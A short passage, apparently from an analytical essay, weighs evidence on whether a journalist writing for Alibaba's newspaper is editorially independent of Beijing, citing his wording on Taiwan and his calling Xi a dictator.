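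The Paraguay article is modest evidence of independence. Patrick writes that Beijing "lashed out" and calls Taiwan a self-ruled island "that China claims as its own territory", phrases that Chinese state media would be unlikely to use. The article does not rule out pressure on more sensitive subjects, such as Xi or Alibaba's dealings with the government.

Patrick would agree with Tsai about some of this, since he has also complained about the American and British press. But he was already working for Alibaba's newspaper when he called Xi a dictator in his interview with Lopes, and he was still writing for it two years later.
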